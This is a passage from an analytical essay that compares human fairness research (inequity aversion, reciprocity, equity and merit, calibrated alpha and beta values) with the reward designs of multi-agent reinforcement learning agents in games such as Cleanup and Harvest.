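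- accept: 2 + ρ × (−1.5) × 4 = 2 − 6ρ
- reject: 0 + ρ × (−1.5) × (−4) = 6ρ

The responder rejects if ρ is above 1/6. Repeating the calculation for the other games gives:

| Alternative to 8/2 | Kindness of offering 8/2 | Responder rejects if | Actual rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | −1.5 | ρ > 1/6 | 44% |
| 2/8 | −3 | ρ > 1/12 | 27% |
| 8/2 | 0 | never | 18% |
| 10/0 | +1 | never | 9% |

This formula explains why people reject more often when the proposer could have shared equally, which no value of alpha can do. But it predicts that nobody rejects in the last two games, and that rejections are most common when the alternative is 2/8. (Rabin divided kindness by the range of possible payoffs, which makes the first two games equal.) People apparently don't blame a proposer much for declining to give away 8 out of 10. Falk and Fischbacher (2006) dealt with both problems by starting with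 the gap between the two players' payoffs and adjusting it for intentions. In the dice experiment, only their kind of theory fitted both the strong response to people and the weak response to dice.

Beliefs also create a problem, because a responder with fixed preferences can accept or reject the same offer depending on what they think the proposer expected, and either expectation turns out to be correct. For example, a responder with a ρ of 0.13 accepts 8/2 if they think the proposer expected them to, since their ρ is below 1/6. If they think the proposer expected a rejection, they see the proposer as having knowingly chosen to give them 0 instead of 5. The kindness of the offer then falls to −2.5, and the responder rejects it because the threshold for rejection is now a ρ of 0.1.

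Models of this kind often have several such equilibria, and some are odd. Fehr and Charness point out that in this game, Rabin's theory allows an equilibrium in which the proposer offers 8/2 knowing that the responder will refuse it, though it's hard to see why anyone would do that. In the game with the dice, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory allows B to regard taking 6 as friendlier than taking 5 if both players expect B to punish only taking 5.

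Cox and colleagues leave beliefs out of their model. In its simplest version, a person who receives m when the other person receives y values the outcome at m + θy, where θ is an emotional state that rises when the other person's choice was generous relative to some reference payoff. Here θ is the tangent of the SVO angle, so a person's orientation shifts with how the other person behaves. This model would be much easier to build into an agent than one that depends on beliefs, since a program can record what the other player did and could have done. However, Cox and colleagues estimate the reference payoff separately for each game from the choices in that game, so the model describes the four rejection rates more than it predicts them.

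### The same test for learning agents

The Fehr–Schmidt and SVO rewards used in learning agents have no term for kindness. The responder in de Jong and colleagues' bargaining experiments had an alpha of 0.6, so it would refuse an offer of 2 out of 10 in all four games. In Harvest, an apple adds the same amount to an agent's smoothed reward whether the agent found it by luck or stripped a patch to get it. Even Mohamed and colleagues' look-ahead agents, which observe the others' behaviour, are penalised only for gaps in rewards.

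In Take apples, the envious agents that Hughes and colleagues trained pressed a button that destroyed their neighbour's apples, even though the neighbour had more only because the designers had put them there. The closest human case is the 8/2 offer made when the proposer had no alternative, which 82% of responders accepted. The comparison is imperfect because responders lost 2 if they rejected the offer, while the agents lost nothing by pressing the button.

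A defender of these agents could reply that their behaviour depends on the policy as well as the reward function, and the policy responds to what the agent sees, including other agents' actions. Suppose one agent in Harvest is ahead because it strips patches, and another because it started near more apples by chance. Fining the first may make it retreat, which saves apples and reduces the fining agent's envy for the rest of the episode, while fining the second changes nothing useful. An envious agent could therefore learn to fine only the first, and an observer might well conclude that it punishes bad behaviour but not good luck.

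Hughes and colleagues rely on something similar to explain why defectors would receive most of the fines. They suggest that agents may avoid a punisher by behaving cooperatively, and that punishers avoid fining each other for fear of retaliation. Both reasons concern what happens after the fine, and neither requires the agent to care how someone got ahead.

This is strategy rather than preference, because the agent distinguishes between the two cases only while doing so increases its reward. The last step of an episode separates the two explanations, because a fully trained agent then picks the action with the highest immediate reward. If two histories end with the same smoothed rewards and the same options, each action has the same immediate reward in both, so the agent has no reason to treat a thief differently from a lucky neighbour.

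An experimenter could test this by letting an agent fine another player at the last step, after that player gains from either a deliberate grab or a random windfall of the same size and timing. A selfish agent should fine in neither case. An inequity-averse agent should fine in both if the other player is far enough ahead, and an agent that cares about intentions should fine only after the grab. The agent would need to know which step is the last and have enough practice with last steps, since otherwise it might fine out of a habit that was rewarded earlier in the episode.

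The human experiments come close to this design. Fehr and Schmidt (2000), in *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity*, stress that experimenters can have strangers meet only once and anonymously, which rules out long-term self-interest. Even so, responders reject offers below 20% with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. People, too, may bring habits into the laboratory from a life of repeated encounters. Cox and Deck found no significant intention-based punishment in the 5/5 game when even the experimenter couldn't tell who had made which choice, so some of the human effect may depend on being observed.

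### Agents built to reciprocate

Designers can build a response to other agents' behaviour directly into an agent. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes two earlier attempts by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich. In both, the agent first learns one policy for cooperating and one for defecting, then switches between them by a hand-written rule. One agent judges its partner's last action by simulating where that action leads. The other tracks its own recent rewards and defects when they are too low, so it can mistake a run of bad luck for defection. The first agent therefore comes closer to what the human responders did.

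Eccles and colleagues wanted agents that learn which acts deserve a response. They trained selfish agents, called innovators, alongside imitators, which get an extra reward for being as nice as the innovator. An imitator estimates the niceness of an action a in a state s as

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the total future reward the imitator can expect if the innovator takes that action, and V is what it can expect from that state on average, given how the innovator usually behaves. A running total N of these values, in which older acts fade, measures how nice each agent has recently been. The imitator's extra reward is −(N of imitator − N of innovator)², so it loses reward by being either nastier or nicer than the innovator.

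In the two-player game Coins, a player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes the other player lose 2. The imitators learned to rate these thefts at −0.35 on average and everything else at about zero, though no one told them which acts were harmful. Pairs with an imitator earned more than selfish pairs, but less than Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulating agent, which achieves near-perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think that agent gives its partner a clearer signal because it switches between two distinct policies.

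Groups with one innovator and four imitators also did much better than selfish groups in Cleanup, where the innovator periodically went to clean the river and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, selfish groups collected their apples, on average, only 10% of the way through the episode, compared with 50% for a perfectly steady harvest. Groups with imitators used up the apples more slowly.

Eccles and colleagues then put several copies of a trained Cleanup innovator together without imitators and let them continue learning, and the copies' contributions quickly fell. The innovators had been cooperating because imitators responded to their behavior, so their cooperation was strategic in the same sense as selective fining. The imitators' cooperation is not strategic in this sense, because they would be rewarded for matching even at a last step.

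The niceness measure does surprisingly well on the 8/2 offer. The calculation here treats the choices of the 45 human proposers as the "usual" behaviour and assumes that responders accept everything. When the alternative was 5/5, a responder could expect (31 × 5 + 14 × 2)/45, or 4.07, so an offer of 2 has a niceness of −2.07. When the alternative was 2/8, the niceness is −1.6, because only 12 proposers chose 2/8. In the other two games it is zero. The offer is therefore less nice when the alternative was 5/5 than when it was 2/8, which matches the responders' higher rejection rate in the 5/5 game. The simple kindness measure gave the opposite order. Because Q is an average over what might follow an action, the niceness measure also does not count harm that comes purely from bad luck.

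The niceness rating still doesn't measure intention. An innovator that takes a coin while exploring at random gets the same rating as one that has learned to steal. More seriously, the imitator compares each act with what that innovator usually does. A proposer who always offers 8/2 and never 5/5 would have a Q equal to V, and so a niceness of zero, although human responders would probably consider this proposer the worst of all.

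The full agent can't play the ultimatum game. An imitator uses the same network to rate its own acts and the innovator's, which works only if both have the same actions and payoffs. In the ultimatum game they don't, because a responder can't answer a low offer with a low offer of its own. Eccles and colleagues also didn't compare deliberate with accidental harm in their own games, so their results show that agents can learn to answer harmful acts in kind, but not whether those agents would spare someone who had no choice.

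## Effort, entitlement and the choice of whom to compare with

Equality means everyone gets the same amount, while equity means people get amounts in line with what they contributed or can otherwise claim. The two coincide when nobody has a stronger claim than anyone else, and Fehr and Schmidt equated them only for such settings. Cleanup differs because some agents do work that all the others depend on.

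The idea of equity as a ratio goes back to the psychologist John Stacey Adams, who proposed it in the 1960s. In his theory, two people are in an equitable relationship if

own outcome / own input = other's outcome / other's input

If one person works 30 hours for 300 and another works 20 hours for 200, their pay is equitable but unequal. Almost anything can count as an input or an outcome, so equity theory makes precise predictions only once a researcher specifies both, for example work output as the input and money as the outcome.

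People seem to settle somewhere between an equal split and one proportional to contribution. Fehr and Charness describe a 1973 experiment by Mikula in which pairs of Austrian army recruits earned a joint payoff and one recruit then divided it. When one had contributed 62.5% and the other 37.5%, the better performers claimed 54.5% on average and the weaker ones 42.7%. The weaker performers, who had the most to gain from an equal split, departed further from it than the better performers did. But experiments of this kind often deceived participants about their partner or their performance, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

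Later experiments by economists avoided deception and still found that earning the money matters. Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren showed in 2002 that dictators keep a larger share when they have earned the money themselves. Dictators also respect what the other person has earned, which suggests that the effect is not just selfishness. In a 2000 experiment by James Konow, pairs of subjects first produced letters, and the dictators then moved the division closer to each person's share of the work. Konow also asked students with nothing at stake to divide other people's earnings. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that these spectators mostly divided the money in proportion to performance.

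In the Fehr–Schmidt model, who earned the money does not affect how much a dictator gives, unless the model subtracts effort from payoffs.

### Four ways to divide 800 kroner

In the 2007 study *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues separated effort from luck by letting people choose how much to invest but not their rate of return. Each of 96 Norwegian business students received 300 kroner, about $50, and could invest 0, 100 or 200 in each of two games. A computer randomly assigned each student a return that doubled or quadrupled their investments. In each game, the students then saw what they and a partner had invested and produced, and each proposed a division of the total. One proposal, chosen at random, determined what the two received.

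Suppose the first player invests 200 at a return of 2 and the second invests 100 at a return of 4. Both produce 400, so there are 800 kroner to divide. An inequality-averse person who counts the investments as costs wants both players to end up with the same amount after subtracting them. With q for investment and X for the total, the first player's share is then

1/2 + (q₁ − q₂)/(2X) = 1/2 + 100/1,600 = 0.5625

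| Principle | First player's share | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | 1/2 | 400 | 400 |
| Inequality aversion, net of investment | 0.5625 | 450 | 350 |
| Reward for investment | 2/3 | 533 | 267 |
| Reward for output | 1/2 | 400 | 400 |

Inequality aversion only refunds the first player's extra 100. Rewarding investment, which Cappelen and colleagues call liberal egalitarianism, goes much further and gives the first player twice as much as the second, in line with Adams's ratio. Rewarding output, which they call libertarianism, also lets people keep what luck brought them. It gives the same split as strict equality in this example only because the second player's high return exactly offsets the smaller investment. If both players had invested 200, rewarding output would give the first player a third, while the other three principles would give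 half.

Cappelen and colleagues describe strict equality as closely related to the Fehr–Schmidt model. Fehr and Charness treat the two as different principles because they apply the model to payoffs net of investment. Fehr and Charness seem right about the formula, which covers everything a player takes home. But the two principles are hard to distinguish in Cappelen and colleagues' experiment, because the divisions they prescribe often differ by only 50 kroner and 184 of the 190 proposals were in multiples of 100 kroner.

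The students also cared about money, so their proposals didn't reveal their ideals directly. Cappelen and colleagues assumed that each student maximises

U = y − γ(y − m)²/(2X)

where y is what the student keeps, m is what the student considers fair and γ is how much fairness matters to them. The best choice is to keep m + X/γ. A first player who keeps 560 of the 800 could be a strict egalitarian with a γ of 5, since 400 + 160 = 560, or a liberal egalitarian with a γ of 30, since 533 + 27 = 560. The way a person's proposals change across partners helps to separate the two cases.

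Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. The standard errors are large, at 7 to 9 percentage points. A later study of Norwegian and German students, which Fehr and Charness also cite, put the shares at 22.5%, 42.5% and 35%. In both studies, more than half the students thought a fair division depends on what people invested or produced.

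The ideals don't seem to be mere excuses. A student who picked the most convenient ideal each time could have justified taking an average of 59.3% when the players differed in investment or return, compared with 50% when they didn't. The students took 73% when the players differed and 71% when they didn't, and the difference between those two figures isn't statistically significant.

The evidence above does not show directly that the people the Fehr–Schmidt model describes care about merit, since a different group might. In a study that Fehr and Charness summarise, Fehr, Epper and Senn first classified people using games where nobody had earned anything. Of the inequality-averse people, 60% later showed a concern for merit, for example by giving more to a better performer, and the other 40% always chose an equal split. The selfish people mostly ignored merit when their own money was at stake.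 So most inequality-averse people appear to treat equality as the fair default when nobody has a better claim.

### Luck and merit in 60 countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, is the largest study of this question, with more than 65,000 participants in 60 countries. Each acted as a spectator who could redistribute money between two real online workers, one of whom had received $6 and the other nothing. In the luck version, a lottery had determined who got the $6, and in the merit version, it had gone to the more productive worker. Another version also used a lottery, but each dollar the poorer worker gained cost the richer one two dollars.

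The study uses a Gini coefficient to measure the inequality that spectators left in place. The coefficient runs from 0 for an equal split to 1 if one worker keeps everything, and for two workers it is the gap between them divided by the total. Fehr and Charness, who used drafts from 2021 and 2022, report that merit raised the average by 0.26 over luck, which means a gap about $1.56 wider. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, an account of the 2025 version, gives averages of 0.366 for luck and 0.678 for merit, a difference of 0.31. It isn't clear why the figure changed, but both differences are far larger than the effect of making redistribution costly, which was about 0.05 in both accounts.

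Countries differ widely from these averages. According to Fehr and Charness, merit raised accepted inequality by 50 to 60 points in countries such as Canada, Australia and Portugal, and by almost nothing in India and China, where spectators already left most lottery winnings alone. The study estimates each country's mix of fairness ideals by comparing the merit and luck versions. If 70% of a country's spectators accept inequality from merit and 15% accept it from luck, it counts 30% as egalitarian, 15% as libertarian and the remaining 55% as meritocratic. By this method, almost 75% of people in India and China are libertarian, compared with 10–15% in Canada, Australia and Norway. The egalitarian share is about 20–30% in most countries.

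Different understandings of luck may explain some of this. Bertil Tungodden, who worked on the study, points out in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that some cultures have no concept of luck and see a meaning in everything that happens. But Pamela Jakiela found a similar contrast in 2015 with a roll of a die. Dictators in rural Kenyan villages behaved much the same whether the die or someone's work had determined the amount of money, while US students gave significantly more to whoever had worked for it.

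The 60-country study is only indirect evidence against the Fehr–Schmidt formula. The formula covers only gaps between a person and others, so a spectator who is richer than both workers should be indifferent to how the $6 is divided between them. The study does show that equality is a poor guide to what many people consider fair. But spectators give up none of their own money, and Fehr and Charness warn that such designs can overstate how much people's fairness principles affect their behaviour.

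People who reward merit don't reward effort alone. *The Talent Paradox* reports that people accept inequality due to talent even when the talent is beyond a person's control, perhaps because they think someone who acts on a talent owns the results. Fehr and Charness cite several studies in which most people judged workers by their actual performance, even after learning that some had faced worse opportunities. A designer who wants agents to recognise merit as people do therefore has to decide whether to count effort or results.

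### Workers and idlers in Cleanup

The Cleanup agents have no measure of effort or entitlement. Cleaning brings no direct reward or penalty, so it affects an agent's own reward only through the apples the agent misses while cleaning, and an idle agent misses apples in the same way.

Suppose three agents have smoothed rewards of 40, 10 and 10. The first has been harvesting, the second cleaning and the third doing nothing. The cleaner and the idler each incur an envy penalty of α × 30/2, or 15α. The harvester incurs a guilt penalty of 30β, which an extra apple reduces by the same amount whether it goes to the cleaner or the idler. In Adams's terms, the cleaner and the idler are opposite cases, since the cleaner gets too little for its work and the idler gets 10 for doing no work.

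An agent that works more than an idler can also incur a penalty for it. Suppose one agent cleans half the time and still collects 60 apples, while the other never cleans and collects 20. In the static two-person formula, the worker loses 40β for being ahead. The idler loses more. With the alpha of 5 and beta of 0.05 that Hughes and colleagues found most effective, its utility is 20 − 5 × 40 = −180. Fining the worker would leave the idler with 19 apples and the worker with 10, raising the idler's utility to 19 − 0.05 × 9 = 18.55. The idler therefore gains a lot by punishing the agent whose cleaning made its apples possible, at least until it learns that the worker may respond by cleaning less.

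If each cleaning shot directly reduced an agent's reward by, say, 0.1, the formula would treat cleaning like the investment in the kroner example. An agent that had fired 100 more shots than another would need 10 more apples for the two to count as equal. This would bring the agents closer to what Fehr and Charness mean by inequality aversion, but it would also give selfish agents another reason not to clean.

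A defender could reply that the agents don't need to recognise effort, because penalising harvesters gets the river cleaned anyway. Hughes and colleagues argue that guilty agents quickly learn that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce their guilt, since it creates apples for others. This is a good reply if the goal is only to raise the harvest, and the gains from guilt in Cleanup support it. When agents are alike, those with more apples have usually done little cleaning, so the gap in apples is a reasonable stand-in for the gap in work. If the agents that have eaten most also clean next, the work may rotate.

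The number of apples an agent has eaten is a less reliable stand-in for effort when deciding who should clean. Guilt pushes the agents that have eaten most to clean, and these aren't always the ones that have cleaned least. An idler with few apples feels no guilt, and its envy gives it reasons to eat more or to fine someone, but not to clean. In Mohamed and colleagues' rerun, the poorest agents did most of the cleaning.

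The stand-in also fails when agents differ in luck. In Demir and colleagues' version of Harvest, apples were worth more to some agents than to others. That difference is a matter of luck, like the randomly assigned rate of return in the kroner experiment.

### Adding contribution to the reward

Demir and colleagues' remedy was to rescale each agent's rewards to its own past range. If two agents with different apple values both do as well as they usually can, the gap between their rewards then no longer counts as inequality. This resembles the libertarian ideal, since each agent keeps what its luck allows it to produce. A liberal egalitarian would want to compensate the agents with low-value apples, because they had no control over that value.

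The look-ahead agents of Mohamed and colleagues count the apples that a cleaner can expect later, so cleaning reduces the compensation that the cleaner seems to need, whereas in Adams's equity theory it increases what the cleaner is owed. Priority awareness, which de Jong and colleagues proposed in 2008, could give a cleaner a larger claim, but somebody has to set the priorities by hand.

A designer could also use contribution directly. Adams's ratio is awkward for this, because it's undefined for an agent that contributes nothing. Fehr and Charness suggest a utility function that avoids the problem by comparing a person's payoff y with a fair share s of the total X:

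U = y − α · max(sX − y, 0) − β · max(y − sX, 0)

In Cleanup, s could be an agent's share of all the waste removed. Suppose the group has collected 100 apples. An idler that has 10 apples and has done no cleaning has a fair share of zero, so it incurs a guilt penalty of 10β even if everyone else has more. A cleaner that has 10 apples and removed half the waste has a fair share of 50, so it incurs an envy penalty of 40α. The formula now treats the two agents differently, and the idler has a reason to clean.

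However, it may discourage the agents that already clean. Suppose an agent has 20 apples and removed 10 of the 50 units, so it has its fair share. If it removes 10 more while the apples stay the same, its fair share rises from a fifth to a third. It is now owed 33 apples but has only 20, so it incurs a penalty of about 13α for having worked harder. The new apples that grow might make up for this, but other agents may eat them first. A stronger claim can benefit a person because others may honour it, but under this reward function an agent whose claim nobody honours only incurs penalties.

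The designer would also have to choose how to measure each agent's cleaning. Counting units of waste removed would favour an agent that happens to start near the river. Counting time spent cleaning would be closer to measuring effort, but an agent could earn credit by firing the beam at clean water. Shares strictly proportional to cleaning would also give nothing to agents that only harvest, which is harsher than anything Mikula's recruits did. A mixture of equal and proportional shares would be closer to their behaviour.

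### Whom people compare themselves with

The Fehr–Schmidt formula averages over all the other players, which makes sense in a laboratory game where no one else is present. Outside the laboratory, someone has to decide whom to include. Fehr and Wu, in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations* (2026), list this among the field's main unsolved problems. They conclude from recent meta-analyses that people are unlikely to compare themselves with the whole population. Comparisons should be strongest with others who are similar, nearby and socially close, and whose outcomes are informative about one's own.

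The evidence they cite fits this. People regard inequality among their co-workers, or among people with the same education, as much more unfair than overall inequality. Learning their rank in a group affects people's satisfaction least when the group is the whole nation. The comparison group also changes with the subject, so a person may look to co-workers when judging wages and to neighbours when judging housing. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports a related pattern in altruism. In its surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries, how much altruism depends on the relationship to the other person varies systematically with age and religiosity.

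The inequity-averse agents apply the same α and β to everyone else in the game and compare themselves with each player in turn, while the agents with an SVO target use the others' average. The two methods can give different results. If an agent has 10 and the others have 0, 0, 20 and 20, the others' average is also 10, so an agent with a 45° target is on target, but a Fehr–Schmidt agent incurs a penalty of 5α + 5β.

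Weighting some agents more heavily than others in the comparison, instead of equally, would be easy but wouldn't necessarily improve cooperation. Suppose a Cleanup group has two cleaners with 10 each and three harvesters with 40 each. If everyone compares with everyone, each cleaner has an envy penalty of 22.5α and each harvester a guilt penalty of 15β. If agents compare only with others in the same role, as people often do at work, all the penalties disappear. The harvesters then have no guilt to motivate them to clean, and a permanent split between poor cleaners and rich harvesters counts as fair. So in this game, choosing comparison groups as people often do could remove the incentive that made inequity aversion useful.

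Each of Hughes and colleagues' agents also receives the smoothed rewards of other agents, even those it can't see, whereas people often have to guess what others earn. In this respect, the Cleanup agents are more like employees of a company that continuously publishes all salaries than like people sharing a fishery. Fehr and Wu expect comparisons to become stronger when institutions make others' earnings visible, and they cite experiments in which unequal pay among comparable workers sharply reduced effort and cooperation.

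An agent could instead count the apples it sees others eat. Since the river and the field are in different parts of the map, harvesters and cleaners would mostly see others in their own role. Their comparison groups would become local even though no one designed them to be, and the harvesters' guilt towards the cleaners would probably weaken for the same reason as in the role-based example. Mohamed and colleagues' agents that estimated each other's rewards still cooperated in Cleanup, but they could see the whole map, so their success is weak evidence about agents with a narrow view.

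## Parameters, individual differences and competition

The Fehr–Schmidt formula's predictions depend heavily on the values of alpha and beta. Fehr and Schmidt inferred theirs from how people play the ultimatum game, then checked whether the same values fitted markets and group projects. Designers of learning agents can instead pick whichever values make the agents perform well.

### The 1999 calibration

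Fehr and Schmidt inferred their parameters from the offers that people make and reject. In every experiment they reviewed, some responders rejected offers close to an equal split, so Fehr and Schmidt gave 10% of people an alpha of 4. They assumed that 30% insist on at least a third of the sum, 30% insist on at least a quarter, and 30% accept anything. They based beta on the proposers' offers. Roughly 40% of proposers offered half, 30% offered between 40% and 50%, and 30% offered less.

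| Alpha | Share of people | Smallest share accepted | Beta | Share of people | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 0 | 30% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% | 0.25 | 30% | 44% |
| 1 | 30% | 33% | 0.6 | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% | | | |

(The two halves of the table are separate, so a row doesn't describe one person.)

Even a selfish proposer should be fairly generous to these responders. They accept an offer of a third of the sum 90% of the time, so it earns the proposer 0.9 × 2/3, or 60% of the sum, on average. They accept an offer of a quarter only 60% of the time, so it earns the proposer 45%.

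The offers only narrow beta to a range. Any beta between 0.235 and 0.5 makes 44% the best offer, and any beta above 0.5 leads to an equal split. The values 0.25 and 0.6 are therefore choices within these ranges, and the choice of 0.6 matters a lot.

### Why fair-minded people accept 3%

The model's main success is explaining both fair and ruthless behaviour with the same preferences. In a market experiment run in four countries, nine proposers competed to make a deal with a single responder, who could accept only the highest offer. Within about six rounds the responder was getting almost everything. Fehr and Schmidt proved that their model predicts this for any alphas and betas, because a proposer who loses the contest ends up behind anyway and does better by outbidding the others.

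Competition between responders has a similar effect. In another experiment, one proposer made an offer to five responders, and a random draw decided which of those who accepted would get it. By the fifth and last round, the average offer had dropped to 15%, and 71% of responders were willing to accept nothing, although the calibration gives only 30% of people an alpha of 0.

Fehr and Charness illustrate the logic with two responders who would each refuse anything below 40% in an ordinary ultimatum game, but who now face an offer of 3%. A threshold of 40% corresponds to an alpha of 2. Let beta be 0.5 and the sum 100. If one responder gets the 3, the payoffs are 97, 3 and 0, and the responders' utilities are:

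- with the 3: 3 − 2 × 94/2 − 0.5 × 3/2 = −91.75
- with nothing: 0 − 2 × (97 + 3)/2 = −100

If both accept, each has an even chance of either result, for an average of about −95.9. If both reject, everyone gets 0.

| | Other responder accepts | Other responder rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the 3% | −95.9 | −91.8 |
| Reject the 3% | −100 | 0 |

A responder should accept if they expect the other to accept, since refusing wouldn't prevent the unequal outcome, and refuse if they expect the other to refuse. With these numbers, accepting is better only if the other has more than about a 96% chance of accepting, because refusing together is so much better than winning the 3. So competition makes these two people act selfishly only if they are also nearly certain that the other will accept. Fehr and Charness cite experimental evidence that such beliefs are a key driver of what responders do.

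It's easier to be certain that someone will accept an offer if one of the responders is selfish, because a responder with an alpha of 0 gains from accepting no matter what the others do. Under the 1999 calibration, 83% of groups of five responders contain at least one such person.

The bargaining experiments of de Jong and colleagues and the gridworld experiments of Hughes and colleagues include no market of this kind, so they don't show whether learning agents reproduce the result. It may not appear automatically, because de Jong and colleagues' agents reject any division that gives them a negative utility. That rule is right in an ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves everyone with 0, but in this market it would make an agent refuse the 3% even if the other agent was certain to accept.

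If two agents with an alpha of 2 learned by trial and error when to accept, and began by accepting half the time, accepting would score about −94 on average and refusing −50, so both would probably learn to refuse. If one of them were selfish, it would learn to accept every time, and the fair-minded agent should then learn to accept too. The human result might therefore appear in a mixed population but not in a uniform one.

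Competition also has much less effect when the winner can retaliate. In gift-exchange experiments, several workers compete for a job, but the one who gets it then chooses how hard to work. Employers offer substantial wages, which don't fall over time, and better-paid workers put in more effort. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that fairness therefore matters more in labour markets than in most markets for goods.

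### How punishment makes selfish people cooperate

The opposite effect appears in the public good game. Suppose four players have 20 units each, and every unit contributed pays 0.4 to each player. If all contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. Selfish players therefore contribute nothing, as did 73% of 1,042 subjects in the last round of the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt compiled.

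Suppose players can punish each other afterwards, at a cost of 0.2 for each unit they take away. One of the three contributors could spend 5 to take 25 from the free-rider, leaving both with 19. Free-riding then earns 19, compared with 32 for contributing, so a selfish player who expects this punishment will contribute.

The threat is credible only if the punisher is envious enough. Punishing gives a utility of 19 − α × 10/3, because the punisher ends up 5 behind each of the other two contributors. Not punishing gives 24 − α × 20/3, so punishing is better if α is above 1.5. The punisher must also be willing to contribute, which requires a β of at least 0.6, since holding back one unit gains 0.6 but puts the player one unit ahead of everyone else. A single player who meets both conditions can be enough to make three selfish players cooperate.

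Fehr and Schmidt calculated from their 1999 calibration that 61.1% of random groups of four meet the conditions for full cooperation. In the experiment they wanted to explain, about 80% of subjects contributed everything when punishment was possible.

In 2010 the economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked argued that the evidence for the Fehr–Schmidt theory was much weaker than its supporters claimed. Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism in a published reply. Some of the calibration's weaknesses are visible in the 1999 paper itself. Its beta of 0.6 is exactly the minimum that the punishment game requires. A beta of 0.55 would explain the ultimatum offers equally well, but then no group would meet that game's conditions.

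The 61.1% also depends on the same people having high alphas and high betas. Alpha can't be smaller than beta, so everyone with a beta of 0.6 must have an alpha of 1 or 4. If the two parameters were unrelated, only about 22% of groups would qualify. Fehr and Schmidt called their test "rather crude" and proposed new experiments, so the calibration is better read as a demonstration that one set of preferences could fit several games than as a measurement.

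Learning agents have reproduced some of this. In Hughes and colleagues' Harvest experiments, a single envious agent made the others hold back, much like the single punisher in the theory, but Mohamed and colleagues' rerun did not reproduce the result. Fehr and Schmidt also predicted that, even with punishment, cooperation would be harder to sustain when a public good is worth more to some players than to others. Demir and colleagues' agents had similar difficulty when apples were worth more to some of them.

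### Measured values and selected values

Since 1999, many researchers have estimated alpha and beta directly. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles, weighted them for precision, and found an average alpha of 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and an average beta of 0.331 (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396). The averages seem fairly robust to the choice of studies. An earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, found averages of 0.426 and 0.290 from only 85 estimates.

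| | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 calibration, average | 0.85 | 0.315 |
| Meta-analysis, all estimates | 0.467 | 0.331 |
| Meta-analysis, strategic games | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Meta-analysis, individual choices | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| De Jong and colleagues' agents, main setting | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Hughes and colleagues' agents, best result | 5 | 0.05 |

The calibration was close for beta, but its alpha was almost double what it should have been. The rule that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead also fits the estimates poorly. Alpha was larger than beta in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates, and 57 of the 145 estimates of alpha were zero or negative. The correlation between the two parameters was only 0.04. These are mostly averages for whole groups of subjects, but Nunnari and Pozzi note that several earlier studies reached a similar conclusion. The 22% above therefore looks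 more realistic than the 61.1%.

People seem much more envious when they play against someone than when they choose between two divisions of money. Nunnari and Pozzi think that alpha also reflects reciprocity in strategic games, because a responder who rejects a low offer may be punishing the proposer as well as objecting to the unequal split. If so, an agent whose alpha comes from ultimatum games is built to treat some of people's dislike of unkindness as a dislike of inequality.

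De Jong and colleagues' agents have parameters near the human averages. Hughes and colleagues' alpha of 5 is higher than the largest of the 145 human estimates, 4.5, and their beta is less than a sixth of the human average. But this compares only nominal values, and smoothing makes both penalties many times stronger. With a decay factor of 0.975 and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent would need an alpha of about 0.016 and a beta of about 0.01 to have effective values close to the human averages.

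Hughes and colleagues' values are the ones that gave the best results in a parameter search. An estimate of a person's alpha can be checked against their behaviour, but an agent's alpha of 5 counts as right if the group harvests a lot of apples. The agent's alpha therefore depends on the game, the learning algorithm and the size of the fine as much as on any view about fairness. For the same reason, the beta of 0.03 in Mohamed and colleagues' rerun does not imply that those agents represent less guilty people.

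The parameter search also weakens the inference from agents to humans. It shows that some degree of envy or guilt can sustain cooperation in these games, but not that the degree found in humans can, which is the more interesting claim. To test that claim, a designer would have to draw the agents' parameters from human estimates, correct for smoothing, and keep the parameters fixed even if the agents did poorly.

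Human preferences are arguably also a product of selection, since evolution and culture presumably favoured whatever worked. Wang and colleagues' experiments with evolved preferences suggest that what selection produces depends heavily on whose success counts. Their agents cooperated when selection rewarded the group but not when each agent's preferences evolved separately. In Cleanup, the evolved preferences also seemed to involve no dislike of inequality, so selection for performance can produce cooperative agents without recovering the Fehr–Schmidt model.

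### Types of people and consistent individuals

An average alpha can hide large differences between people. Fehr and Charness compare nine applications of a test that sorts people by how they treat someone who is ahead of them and someone who is behind:

| Type | Student samples | Broad population samples |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |
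| Envious or spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% |

Inequality aversion is thus fairly rare among the students who take part in most experiments, but it is the most common type in the German and American population samples. Epper, Senn and Fehr (*The Missing Type*, 2024) found an even sharper contrast in Switzerland. They gave 815 members of the public and 65 students the same 12 decisions, some of which let people pay to reduce another person's payoff. A clustering algorithm classed 50.8% of the public as inequality-averse, 34.4% as altruistic and 14.8% as selfish. It sorted the students into only two types, selfish (55%) and altruistic.

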